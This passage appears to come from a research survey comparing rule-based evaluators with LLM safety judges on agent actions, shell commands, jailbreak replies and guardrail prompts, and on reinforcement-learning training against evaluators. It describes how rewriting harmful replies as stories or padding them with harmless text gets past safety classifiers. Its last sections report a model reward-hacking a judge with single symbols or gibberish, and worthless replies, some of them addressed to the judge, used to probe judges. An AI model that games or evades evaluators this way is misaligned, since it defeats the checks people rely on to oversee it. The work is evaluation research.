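On the unfamiliar actions, Haiku and Sonnet both flagged nothing harmless, but Haiku missed 10 dangerous actions and Sonnet missed 2. In the collection of 630, Haiku again flagged no harmless actions but missed the largest share of dangerous ones (12.2%). These results don't support Yang's conclusion that a more capable judge mainly flags fewer harmless actions, because even the smallest one already catches the attacks that rules miss. Only the tuning set, where Haiku flagged 6.8% of harmless actions and Opus flagged none, fits that conclusion reasonably well.

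Yang reports that no judge gave a harmless action the verdict "block", so all 18 of DeepSeek's flags on these actions were only warnings or requests for review. Each judge evaluated 379 harmless actions across the three collections, which puts the true rate of blocks below about 1% for actions like these. The result may depend on the set-up, because the May paper describes DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answering "warn" or "block" for routine work.

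DeepSeek's error counts on the same 630 actions also differed between the two papers. It missed 6 of the 344 dangerous actions in the May paper and 28 in the June paper, while the number of harmless actions it flagged fell from 6 to 3. The May test used DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt, and the June paper gives only the model family, so either the prompt or the model version could explain the difference. Each judge's error rates describe only the model and instructions tested.

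### How much of the rules' score is tuning

Two results in the May paper help explain the drop from 95% to 48%. The first comes from a blocklist of 50 hand-written patterns for well-known dangerous operations, which Yang included as a lower bound. The blocklist scored 49.3% on the 300 actions and 37.9% on the 630. It never flagged a harmless action, but it missed more than 85% of the dangerous ones in both collections.

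The second is AgentTrust's own history. The earliest release that Yang measured had 22 rules and scored 44.3% on the 300 actions. The next had 68 rules with broader patterns and scored 94.0% on the same actions.

These figures suggest that a rule set scores around 40% to 50% on a collection it has barely been fitted to, and AgentTrust's 48.1% on the unfamiliar actions is in that range. The unfamiliar actions may therefore be no harder for unfitted rules than the familiar ones were, and the earlier scores near 95% may mostly reflect fitting. The comparison is rough because AgentTrust had 170 rules by the June test and the blocklist had 50 patterns.

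Because of the patches, results on the 630 actions can't establish how well the rules generalise, although Yang at one point describes those actions as unseen during rule-writing. A score from before the patches would be a better measure of how the rules handle new actions of a familiar kind.

### The attempt to rescue the rules

Yang added the pack of cloud-security rules mentioned earlier to test whether more rules would help. Overall accuracy rose from 48.1% to 56.1%, with 15 more actions judged correctly.

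| Kind of action | Yang's classification | Actions | Rules | With extra rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and persistence | lexical | 22 | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and configuration | mixed | 24 | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud access and secrets | mixed | 20 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Network traffic | semantic | 23 | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build pipelines | semantic | 25 | 36% | 48% | 96% |
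| Software packages | semantic | 20 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring | semantic | 27 | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | semantic | 28 | 29% | 29% | 86% |

The category sizes are worked out from the percentages. They reproduce every entry and add up to 189.

On the 75 actions involving software packages, monitoring or databases, the rules got 34 right with or without the pack, and Opus got 61 right. Yang calls this a negative proof that rules cannot handle threats that depend on intent. But the pack was one person's attempt, and six of its 15 gains were in cloud access, where cloud-security rules should help most.

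According to the May paper, AgentTrust uses the most severe verdict when several rules match an action. Adding a rule can therefore make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, so the pack could not clear any of the 13 harmless actions that the original rules had flagged. This limit matters most for monitoring, a category whose full name in the paper includes "benign hard". If many of the errors in that category were harmless actions that looked suspicious, fixing them would have required narrowing the existing rules or adding exceptions, and the experiment tested neither.

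The division between lexical and semantic threats is also inconsistent. The five categories marked semantic in the table contain 123 actions, but Yang's experiment on reusing past verdicts uses a "semantic slice" of 98. The published results for the slice fit a different set of four categories: databases, monitoring, network traffic, and cloud access and secrets. That set leaves out build pipelines and software packages but includes cloud access, where the extra rules raised accuracy by 30 points.

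Yang offers another rule set, which the paper calls a maximally tuned "cheat" set, as evidence that more tuning would not help. This set scored 47.6% on the unfamiliar actions. But according to the paper's set-up section, the tuning consisted of four additional rules that match invented website names from the older test collections. Those names had little reason to appear in an independently assembled collection, so the result provides almost no evidence of what a determined rule-writer could achieve.

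Evidence from ordinary software projects gives the broader claim some support. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could be enforced by the agent's built-in permission rules. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%, but human labels indicated that the true figure was well below that. The classifier often counted an instruction as enforceable because it involved a command, file path or website that a rule could block, even though the rule could not express the whole condition. Some instructions, such as never committing secrets to a repository, concerned content, which permission rules do not inspect. The study covers only one product's controls, and a program that scans files for secrets could enforce the instruction against committing them.

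### How far the comparison can be trusted

Yang is the paper's only author and developed the system it evaluates. Each category of unfamiliar actions deliberately mixes harmless actions with dangerous ones that resemble them, and Yang predicts that rules will fail on this kind of input. Blind relabelling by the second annotator, who is not an author, provides some protection against biased labels but cannot correct a biased choice of actions.

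Yang counts 52% of the unfamiliar actions as semantic, and the paper describes this mix as deliberately adversarial. The mix alone does not explain the rules' low score. The rules did best on shell commands, at 73%, so no reweighting of the eight categories could raise their overall accuracy above that. There were only 22 shell commands, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 87%, but even the top of that range is below the 95.4% the rules scored on familiar actions.

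The small number of tests in each category matters more for claims about individual categories. On shell commands, Opus got 18 of 22 right and the original rules got 16, which is no evidence that either is better. On databases, Opus got 24 of 28 right and the rules got 8, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The reliability of the labels also limits how high any evaluator could score. If both annotators used each label equally often, a kappa of 0.82 implies that they agreed on about 88% of the 189 actions and disagreed on about 22. The strongest judges scored about 85%, so they may have agreed with the labels nearly as often as the two annotators agreed with each other.

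Yang acknowledges that all three collections are curated. Real traffic would have a different mix of actions and share of dangerous ones, it would change over time, and attackers would adapt to the evaluator. A judge's delay, cost and tendency to refuse to assess hostile content would also need to be measured on live traffic. Yang expects the ranking of rules and judges to carry over to real use, but does not claim that the accuracies will.

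### A second comparison on shell commands

In July 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested part of that ordering in *CARE*, which compared several evaluators on shell commands, the text instructions that agents use to control a computer. (This is not the Liu team that built VerifierBench.) The *CARE* team is independent of AgentTrust, but it developed one of the systems it tested.

Their evaluators see one command and some information about file locations, but not the user's request or the agent's reasoning. Three of them matter here:

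- **Pattern list:** 22 patterns for the most serious destructive and data-stealing operations.
- **Tuned rules:** a program that parses the command, classifies what it does and which files it touches, and checks it against 139 patterns. The researchers set its weights and thresholds on 1,313 development commands.
- **LLM judge:** Qwen3-Coder-30B, which reads the command and answers with one word, "safe" or "dangerous".

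The main test used 549 held-out commands from the same sources as the development commands. Liu and colleagues held out whole template families, so close variants of one command could not appear in both the development and test sets. They then tested on three outside collections of dangerous commands, each with an equal number of harmless ones. Each cell below gives the share of dangerous commands missed, then the share of harmless commands flagged.

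| Test set | Pattern list | Tuned rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources (220 dangerous, 329 harmless) | 83% / 0% | 24% / 2% | 33% / 11% |
| Legitimate tools misused (69 of each) | 65% / 0% | 41% / 16% | 12% / 23% |
| Disguised commands (250 of each) | 61% / 0% | 11% / 13% | 2% / 25% |
| Published exploit code (123 of each) | 30% / 2% | 44% / 9% | 28% / 22% |

The miss rates for the outside collections are calculated from the published F1 scores and flag rates. A separate breakdown of the disguised commands gives slightly lower miss rates, with the tuned rules missing 8% instead of 11%.

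On familiar commands, the tuned rules did better than the judge on both measures. Of the commands that only one of the two classified correctly, the rules were right on 70 and the judge on 20. Yang's rules had no such clear lead. On the collection of 630, four of the five judges flagged fewer harmless actions than the rules did. On the outside collections, the judge caught more dangerous commands but also flagged more harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was clearly higher than the rules' only on misused tools, at 83% against 72%. On disguised commands, the rules scored 88% and the judge 86%. On exploit code, the rules scored 74%, the judge 75% and the short pattern list 84%. Liu and colleagues explain that published exploits often contain stereotyped destructive phrases, which simple patterns recognise.

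The rules' performance fell much less here than in Yang's test. One likely reason is that these collections contain only shell commands, many of which reveal the danger in their text. Rules also did best on shell commands in Yang's test. *CARE* offers little evidence about databases, software packages or actions whose danger depends on who requested them.

The researchers drew the harmless commands from a pool of 547, of which 170 contain dangerous-looking words but have an innocent purpose. This probably helps explain why both evaluators flagged more harmless commands outside the familiar set. The comparison also depends on each evaluator's threshold for flagging. On the familiar commands, a lower threshold cut the rules' misses from 24% to 3% but raised their flags on harmless commands from 2% to 23%. Without results at different thresholds on the outside collections, it isn't clear how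 much of the judge's advantage there comes from telling harmful and harmless commands apart better and how much from flagging more readily.

### When judges flag harmless actions

The judge in *CARE* flagged 22–25% of the harmless outside commands, while Yang's three strongest judges flagged between none and 7%. The *CARE* judge is a smaller model that had to answer in one word, and the harmless commands it saw included the deliberate traps. The results don't show which of these differences explain its higher flag rate, but they do show that LLM judges don't always have a low one.

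*StepGuard* (2026) presents a model trained to check agents' tool calls and examines all 575 mistakes it made on the paper's benchmarks. The model flagged 307 harmless actions and missed 268 dangerous ones. Of the false alarms, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools and 26% were cases in which the agent had handled a suspicious situation safely. The model seems to have reacted to the presence of something risky, much as a crude rule would. The most common kind of miss, at 20%, was a failure to recognise malicious intent, where LLM judges are supposed to have an advantage. These counts don't give error rates because they exclude the actions the model judged correctly.

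When most actions are harmless, an evaluator that flags even a moderate share of them can stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. At the error rates for familiar commands in *CARE*, the tuned rules would stop 76 dangerous commands and about 180 harmless ones, while the judge would stop 67 dangerous commands and more than 1,100 harmless ones. Liu and colleagues also ran the evaluators on 300 ordinary tasks. The agent completed 57.3% of them with no evaluator, 55.7% with the tuned rules and 50.0% with the judge.

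In a final test, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B write 600 commands in response to malicious requests, then ran them in an isolated environment. Without an evaluator, 74.8% ran successfully. The judge reduced this to 51.3% and the tuned rules to 37.3%, so the rules stopped more attacks than the judge, even though none of these commands had been used for tuning. However, the malicious requests came from one of the benchmarks that supplied the development commands, so the attacks may have been fairly familiar inputs for the rules. The judge was also the same model that wrote the commands, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether a judge from another model family would catch more.

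## Labelled tests of safety judges on new attacks, models and styles

A safety judge classifies a model's reply to a harmful request as harmful or not. Researchers use these verdicts to measure the success of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model fulfil a request it should refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts whose replies the judge labels harmful. Flagging harmless replies raises this rate, and missing harmful ones lowers it.

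### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest evaluator for this task is a rule that searches a reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and labels the reply harmful if it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a version still in use, which counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it has at least 10 characters, does not begin with an error or block message from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The researchers could run it on about 215,000 replies at no cost.

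The rule errs in both directions. Suppose someone asks a model for a fake restaurant review:

| Reply | True label | Refusal-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with fake reviews." | harmless | harmless |
| "Fake reviews mislead diners. Try asking real customers to post theirs." | harmless | harmful |
| "I'm sorry business is slow! Here you go: 'Best noodles in town.'" | harmful | harmless |

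The second reply refuses without a stock phrase, and the third complies but contains one. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives a real case like the second reply. A model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent instead warned parents about the danger, and a rule that checks how replies begin scored this as a successful jailbreak.

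LLM judges for this task come in two kinds. Trained safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and the classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark, are language models that developers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Prompted judges are general-purpose models that receive written grading instructions. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared the rule with both kinds on 300 replies that three experts had labelled. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

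| Evaluator | Kind | Harmful replies missed (of 110) | Harmless replies flagged (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | rule | 10 | 122 |
| GPT-4 | prompted | 10 | 19 |
| Llama-3-70B | prompted | 6 | 22 |
| Llama Guard 2 | trained | 12 | 25 |
| HarmBench | trained | 14 | 51 |
| Llama Guard | trained | 67 | 17 |

The rule missed no more harmful replies than GPT-4 did, but it flagged more than six times as many harmless ones. The comparison puts the rule at a slight disadvantage, because 100 of the 300 items came from a collection of innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. A model should answer those requests, but the rule treats any direct answer as harmful.

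A smaller test in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) mostly removes this objection, since its 100 items came from a set of harmful requests. GPT-4 and a keyword rule each missed 5 of the 38 harmful replies, but the rule flagged 33 of the 62 harmless ones, while GPT-4 flagged 3. On ordinary replies, then, the rule mainly errs by counting unusual refusals and useless answers as successful attacks.

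### The same replies, very different success rates

Replacing the rule with an LLM judge doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the attack success rate. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) scored 596 human-labelled replies with the HarmBench classifier and three small prompted judges. Human labellers marked 270 of the replies as harmful, so the true attack success rate was 45.3%. The counts and success rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

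| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 270) | Harmless replies flagged (of 326) | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 7 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 254 | 2 | 3.0% |

Gao concludes that trained classifiers flag too many replies as harmful, while prompted judges miss too many harmful ones. This describes the two Qwen models well but fits Phi-3.5-mini less well, because that judge missed many more harmful replies than the classifier and also had slightly lower precision (81.0% against 83.5%).

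Gao also recommends trained classifiers over prompted judges, but the test favours the HarmBench classifier. The 596 replies are that classifier's own validation set, so they are familiar inputs. The prompted judges were small models that had to answer in one word, and Gao did not tune their instructions. On Chao and colleagues' replies, two much larger prompted judges agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the HarmBench classifier. Gao names refusal-phrase matching as an alternative but did not test it, so the study cannot show whether these judges are better than phrase matching.

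The choice of judge model can determine the result even when the instructions are fixed. When Davis and colleagues gave the same judging prompt to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Some mistakes come from judges reacting to a reply's topic. For example, a model was asked about secretly mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices and replied with advice on investigating a compromised wallet, which an LLM judge counted as a successful attack.

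Davis and colleagues propose splitting the judgment into narrower steps. First, a model sees only the reply and writes down the request that the reply would answer. A second step generates similar decoy requests, and a third compares the reconstruction and each decoy with the original request. The reply counts as harmful only if the reconstruction matches the original better than the decoy does in most of these comparisons. The method cut the range for the same attack from 82 points to 12 and had the lowest average error against human labels on two benchmarks, but it misses harmful replies that contain too little detail to reconstruct a request.

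### Rewriting replies in another style

A safety judge should give a harmful reply the same verdict whether it is written as a list or a story. *Know Thy Judge*, from March 2025, tested this on 100 of Chao and colleagues' replies, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning. A person then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched at least 99% of the original ones for every style.

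Each cell gives the harmful replies missed (of 50), then the harmless replies flagged (of 50):

| Trained classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 of 50 when they were turned into stories. This is the paper's headline increase of 0.24 in the share of harmful replies missed. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because McNemar's test gives a p-value of at most 0.023 however the two sets of misses overlap. WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6 misses is weaker evidence, with a p-value of at least 0.06.

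The three classifiers that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general drop in flagging. A lower threshold might recover some of the misses. Accuracy still fell by 8 points for the HarmBench classifier, 7 for ShieldGemma and 2 for WildGuard, while Llama Guard 3 hardly changed.

A judge's resistance to one kind of change is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. The researchers also surrounded each reply with harmless text, leaving the harmful content intact. WildGuard, the most accurate classifier on the original replies, missed all 50 harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier, which stories had affected most, missed only 6. Gao found a similar pattern with fixed additions of harmless text. The HarmBench classifier had 3.4% of its correct "harmful" verdicts reversed by at least one addition, compared with 57% to 100% for the prompted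 judges.

### Changing the attack, the model and the topic

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest of these human audits, with 6,642 labelled replies. Its researchers collected replies from four models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using direct requests and four kinds of attack. They labelled 2,370 replies and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. Both groups scored replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-item quiz, and a review of 90 of their labels found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

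The study examined three differences from the replies on which developers usually validate judges:

- **Attack shift:** an attack can make a model produce distorted text that looks unlike ordinary harmful replies.
- **Model shift:** the model that wrote the replies may phrase its refusals and answers differently from the models in the validation data.
- **Data shift:** some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

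For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) averaged 57% accuracy.

The shifts interacted. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% accurate on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The 20 combinations average about 137 replies each, so each accuracy is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also varied with the category of harm and the individual request. It averaged 70% on the 41 requests that the judges handled best, but the researchers chose those requests using the judges' accuracy, so some of the improvement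 may be luck.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message jailbreaks, also found large differences between the models being judged. Llama Guard's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.827 on replies from Llama-3.1-8B but 0.124 on replies from Qwen3-8B. Raw agreement differed less, at 92.6% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen, so part of the gap in kappa comes from the more lopsided mix of labels on Qwen's replies.

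### Why moving the threshold did not help

Many judges produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a reply counts as harmful. A judge might rank replies well but look inaccurate because somebody set the threshold badly. The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked this with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve shows the share of harmful replies caught against the share of harmless replies flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half:

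$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}}).$$

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. JailJudge's AUROC on replies from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. At 0.48, a harmful reply was slightly less likely than a harmless one to get the higher score, so lowering the threshold would catch more harmful replies only by flagging harmless ones at about the same rate. Even at 0.64, the best threshold would be only about 60% accurate on a balanced set, if the scores for harmful and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width.

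Combining judges did not help much either, because they often made the same mistakes. Three of the judges were each evaluated on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Their accuracy on those replies was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

### What the coin-flip result covers

The title's comparison with a coin flip applies to a selected group of replies. To save labelling effort, the researchers first ran a separate judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the replies it flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the collection. The collection contains few plain refusals, which most judges recognise, and few harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

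This selection helps explain how the same kind of judge can agree with people about 90% of the time in one test and perform near chance in another. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful replies, 22 of which are harmful. If a judge correctly classifies all the refusals and 55% of both the harmful and the harmless doubtful replies, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. But it flags about 12 of the 22 harmful replies and 35 of the 78 harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 4.7% when the true rate is 2.2%.

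The 22% in this example is based on the paper's counts of 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones. The paper reports 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but it also says that there were fewer replies at higher harm scores, which fits the counts.

Some of the disagreement probably also comes from different definitions of a harmful reply. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work. According to Davis and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier counts a reply as harmful only if it substantively carries out the request. The labellers and the classifier could therefore disagree about a confident but useless answer even if both applied their own definitions correctly.

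None of this makes the published success rates reliable, because researchers use judges to decide these doubtful cases. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed.

### The guardrail gap

Some safety judges check requests before they reach a model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such guardrails on 1,445 prompts. The guardrails judged only the prompts, so the results measure how well they recognise unfamiliar requests, not unfamiliar replies.

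Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The stated gap of 57.2 points compares that 33.8% with the model's 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections. It is not the difference between 33.8% and the overall figure, which would be 51.5 points. The overall figure already includes the new prompts:

$$\frac{1300 \times 91.0\% + 145 \times 33.8\%}{1445} \approx 85.3\%.$$

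The two groups also contain different mixes of prompts. A guardrail should allow 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. An evaluator that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of more than 31 points, although it treated every prompt identically. The share of harmful prompts that each guardrail correctly refused is a better comparison, and the published figures are enough to work it out approximately:

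| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Stated gap (points) | Harmful prompts refused, public | Harmful prompts refused, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50–51% | 46–53% |

The last two columns are ranges because the published accuracies don't determine how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model allowed.

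Qwen3Guard did decline on this measure, but Llama Guard 3's gap comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, since it refused about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. Young ranks Granite Guardian 3.2 as the best at generalising because its gap is small. Its detection of harmful prompts held steady, but so did Llama Guard's. Granite's gap is smaller partly because it also misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts, which lowered its accuracy on the public collection.

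Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may explain Qwen3Guard's decline, but says the study cannot establish this. Another possible explanation is that the new prompts reflect a policy the guardrails were not trained to enforce. In one prompt, a customer asks a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family, which a general safety classifier might reasonably allow. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), which shows that they applied the study's policy consistently but does not rule out this explanation.

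Two guardrails also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, an error that a rule-based evaluator cannot make. This happened in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2, and some of these responses contained the harmful content that the guardrail should have blocked.

### Labels that belong to the prompt

A test with new prompts, attacks and subject models can still be hard to interpret if its labels describe the wrong thing. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested small encoder classifiers, which read the whole text at once and output a label instead of generating words. The smallest handled up to 245 items a second, while Llama Guard 4 handled about 1.3 on the same machine. The encoders learned from the majority verdicts of seven judges, whose agreement on the full set of 563,216 training replies was only 0.23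 after correction for chance.

For the out-of-distribution test, Jeon and colleagues took 1,400 prompts from two benchmarks that they had kept out of training. Four recent models answered each prompt under four attack techniques and two randomness settings, for a total of 44,800 attempts. They removed failures, which left 42,899 replies. When dividing the training data, they kept all replies to the same question together.

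But they say the test labels come directly from the prompts and that nobody labelled the replies. Suppose models refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and comply with 50. If every reply is labelled "harmful" because its prompt was, a perfect judge of replies flags 50 and appears to miss 95%, while an evaluator that flags everything appears to miss none. The encoders could then score well by recognising harmful prompts, even when the reply was a refusal.

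The published results do not fit that description, however. If a judge flags a share $h$ of the replies with precision $P$ and recall $R$, the share labelled harmful must be $hP/R$. For the larger encoder,

$$\frac{hP}{R} = \frac{13.44\% \times 0.304}{0.854} \approx 4.8\%,$$

and the figures for a Claude judge give the same answer. Yet one of the two benchmarks, JailbreakBench, contains 100 harmful prompts, which alone make up 7% of the 1,400. The other, AILuminate, should add more. Labels inherited from prompts would therefore be very unlikely to produce a figure as low as 4.8%. Either the labels used for scoring came from somewhere else or the paper leaves out a step, so the encoders' F1 scores of 0.547 and 0.449 cannot settle how well they judge replies.

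If the 4.8% does represent harmful replies, the rule that checks for refusal phrases at the start of a reply did very badly. It caught 96% of the harmful replies but flagged 74.9% of all replies, so only about one in sixteen flagged replies was harmful.

Jeon and colleagues also report much higher encoder scores, 0.800 and 0.894, on replies where the judges largely agreed, and take this as a sign that noisy labels mainly limited the encoders' scores. But those replies are probably easier to classify, and a classifier trained on the judges' votes should do well where the judges agree, whether or not the judges are right.

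### How far judges generalise

The human-labelled tests show that a safety judge can agree with people on one collection and agree much less on another. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from about 90% on its own validation set to 45% on one group of selected replies, and a rewrite in another style alone tripled its misses. A single validation score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a judge will be on a new attack, subject model or style.

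These tests are weaker evidence on whether judges generalise better than rules, because few of them measured a rule before and after the same change. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) comes closest, in a competition task on classifying text as safe or unsafe. A trained classifier scored 0.834 on familiar validation data and 0.448 on the test data. The team did better with a hybrid, which reached an F1 of 0.66. Claude Sonnet decided whether the request was harmful, and more than 100 patterns in 22 languages were used to detect refusals. Refusals seem to have remained recognisable in the test data, unlike the features the classifier had learned, but the result doesn't isolate the patterns' accuracy because Claude made half of the decision.

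Larger general-purpose models may also cope better than the trained classifiers in most of these studies. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini still agreed with human labels on replies to unusual attacks, including replies written as code. The researchers rejected WildGuard as a judge because it reacts to harmful intent or wording even when the reply does not complete the task. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance, so it errs in the same direction as the refusal-phrase rule.

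The evidence that judges fail to generalise is therefore strongest for small classifiers released in 2023 and 2024. Yang's results on agent actions suggest that frontier models may keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. However, none of these studies tested a frontier judge and a refusal-phrase rule on the same human-labelled replies to both familiar and new attacks.

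## Experiments that train or search against the evaluator

A labelled test measures an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of replies. During training, the replies change because the algorithm makes those that the evaluator passes more common. An error that barely affected the test score can therefore determine most of the evaluator's verdicts later in training.

### How a rare false accept becomes common

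Suppose 0.1% of a model's replies to some hard questions are filler that contains no answer, and an LLM judge accepts filler 60% of the time. The other 99.9% are real attempts, of which 20% are correct, and the judge grades these perfectly. Suppose also that each round of training makes a kind of reply more or less common in proportion to how often it passes:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{pass rate of that kind of reply}}{\text{average pass rate}}.$$

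Filler passes three times as often as a real attempt, so the ratio of filler to real attempts triples every round.

| Round | Filler | Replies passed | Replies correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 95.5% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 36.9% | 11.6% | 74.7% |
| 8 | 86.8% | 54.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |

The judge is the same in every row. Its reward keeps rising while the share of correct replies falls.

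This example ignores that training also improves the real attempts. Filler spreads only while it passes more often than the average reply, so on easy questions, where 70% of real attempts might pass, the same filler would become rarer. A rare pattern may also never start to spread. If the model writes 256 replies per training step, a pattern with a 0.1% share appears about once every four steps.

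### Training with rules and judges in mathematics

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from DeepscaleR. They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several replies to each question (here, eight) and learns from how each reply's reward compares with the rewards of the others in the group. In one run, Math-Verify alone supplied the reward. In the others, the researchers added a small LLM judge through a rescue gate, which let the judge pass replies that Math-Verify had rejected.

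The researchers used GPT-4o as an independent check. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the model answer them, and compared the training reward with one based on GPT-4o's verdicts. A growing gap would mean that the model was gaining reward from the evaluator's mistakes.

One run used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge without further training. Another used a copy fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments, all of which agreed with GPT-4o's. On replies that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

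The run with the better-scoring judge went worse than the run with the untrained judge. After about 450 steps, the better-scoring judge's reward rose sharply while the GPT-4o reward fell, because the model had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters. In the runs with rules alone and with the untrained judge, the training reward stayed close to the GPT-4o reward.

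The researchers repeated the comparison on two other datasets, using general-verifier, a small judge that another team had trained to check answers. The first two columns of scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last column shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Evaluator in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
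| None (base model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + untrained judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules + fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The 55.6 understates the problem with the fine-tuned judge because it is the score of the best checkpoint, before the run collapsed. On the other two datasets, the training reward diverged from the GPT-4o reward sooner, after about 400 and 200 steps, and even the best checkpoint scored below the rules-only run.

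The gain from adding the untrained judge is less certain. The table gives one run per setting, and nearly two-thirds of the 2.3-point gain comes from two of the six benchmarks, Minerva Math and AIME24, which has only 30 questions. The gains from general-verifier on the other datasets make a real benefit more likely.

Huang and colleagues also ran the DeepscaleR experiment with xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge that outputs a verdict without written reasoning. The reward from xVerify-3B was within 0.004 of the GPT-4o reward at all seven checkpoints they list, up to step 550. The model trained in this run reached 21.7% on AIME24, compared with 20.4% in the run with the untrained judge.

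### Probing judges with replies that contain no answer

To see how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues paired each of 471 DeepscaleR problems with 13 kinds of worthless reply, all of which a judge should reject. Some replies contained only symbols or gibberish, some claimed to be correct without giving an answer, and some addressed instructions to the judge. The table gives each judge's false-accept rate averaged over the 13 kinds.

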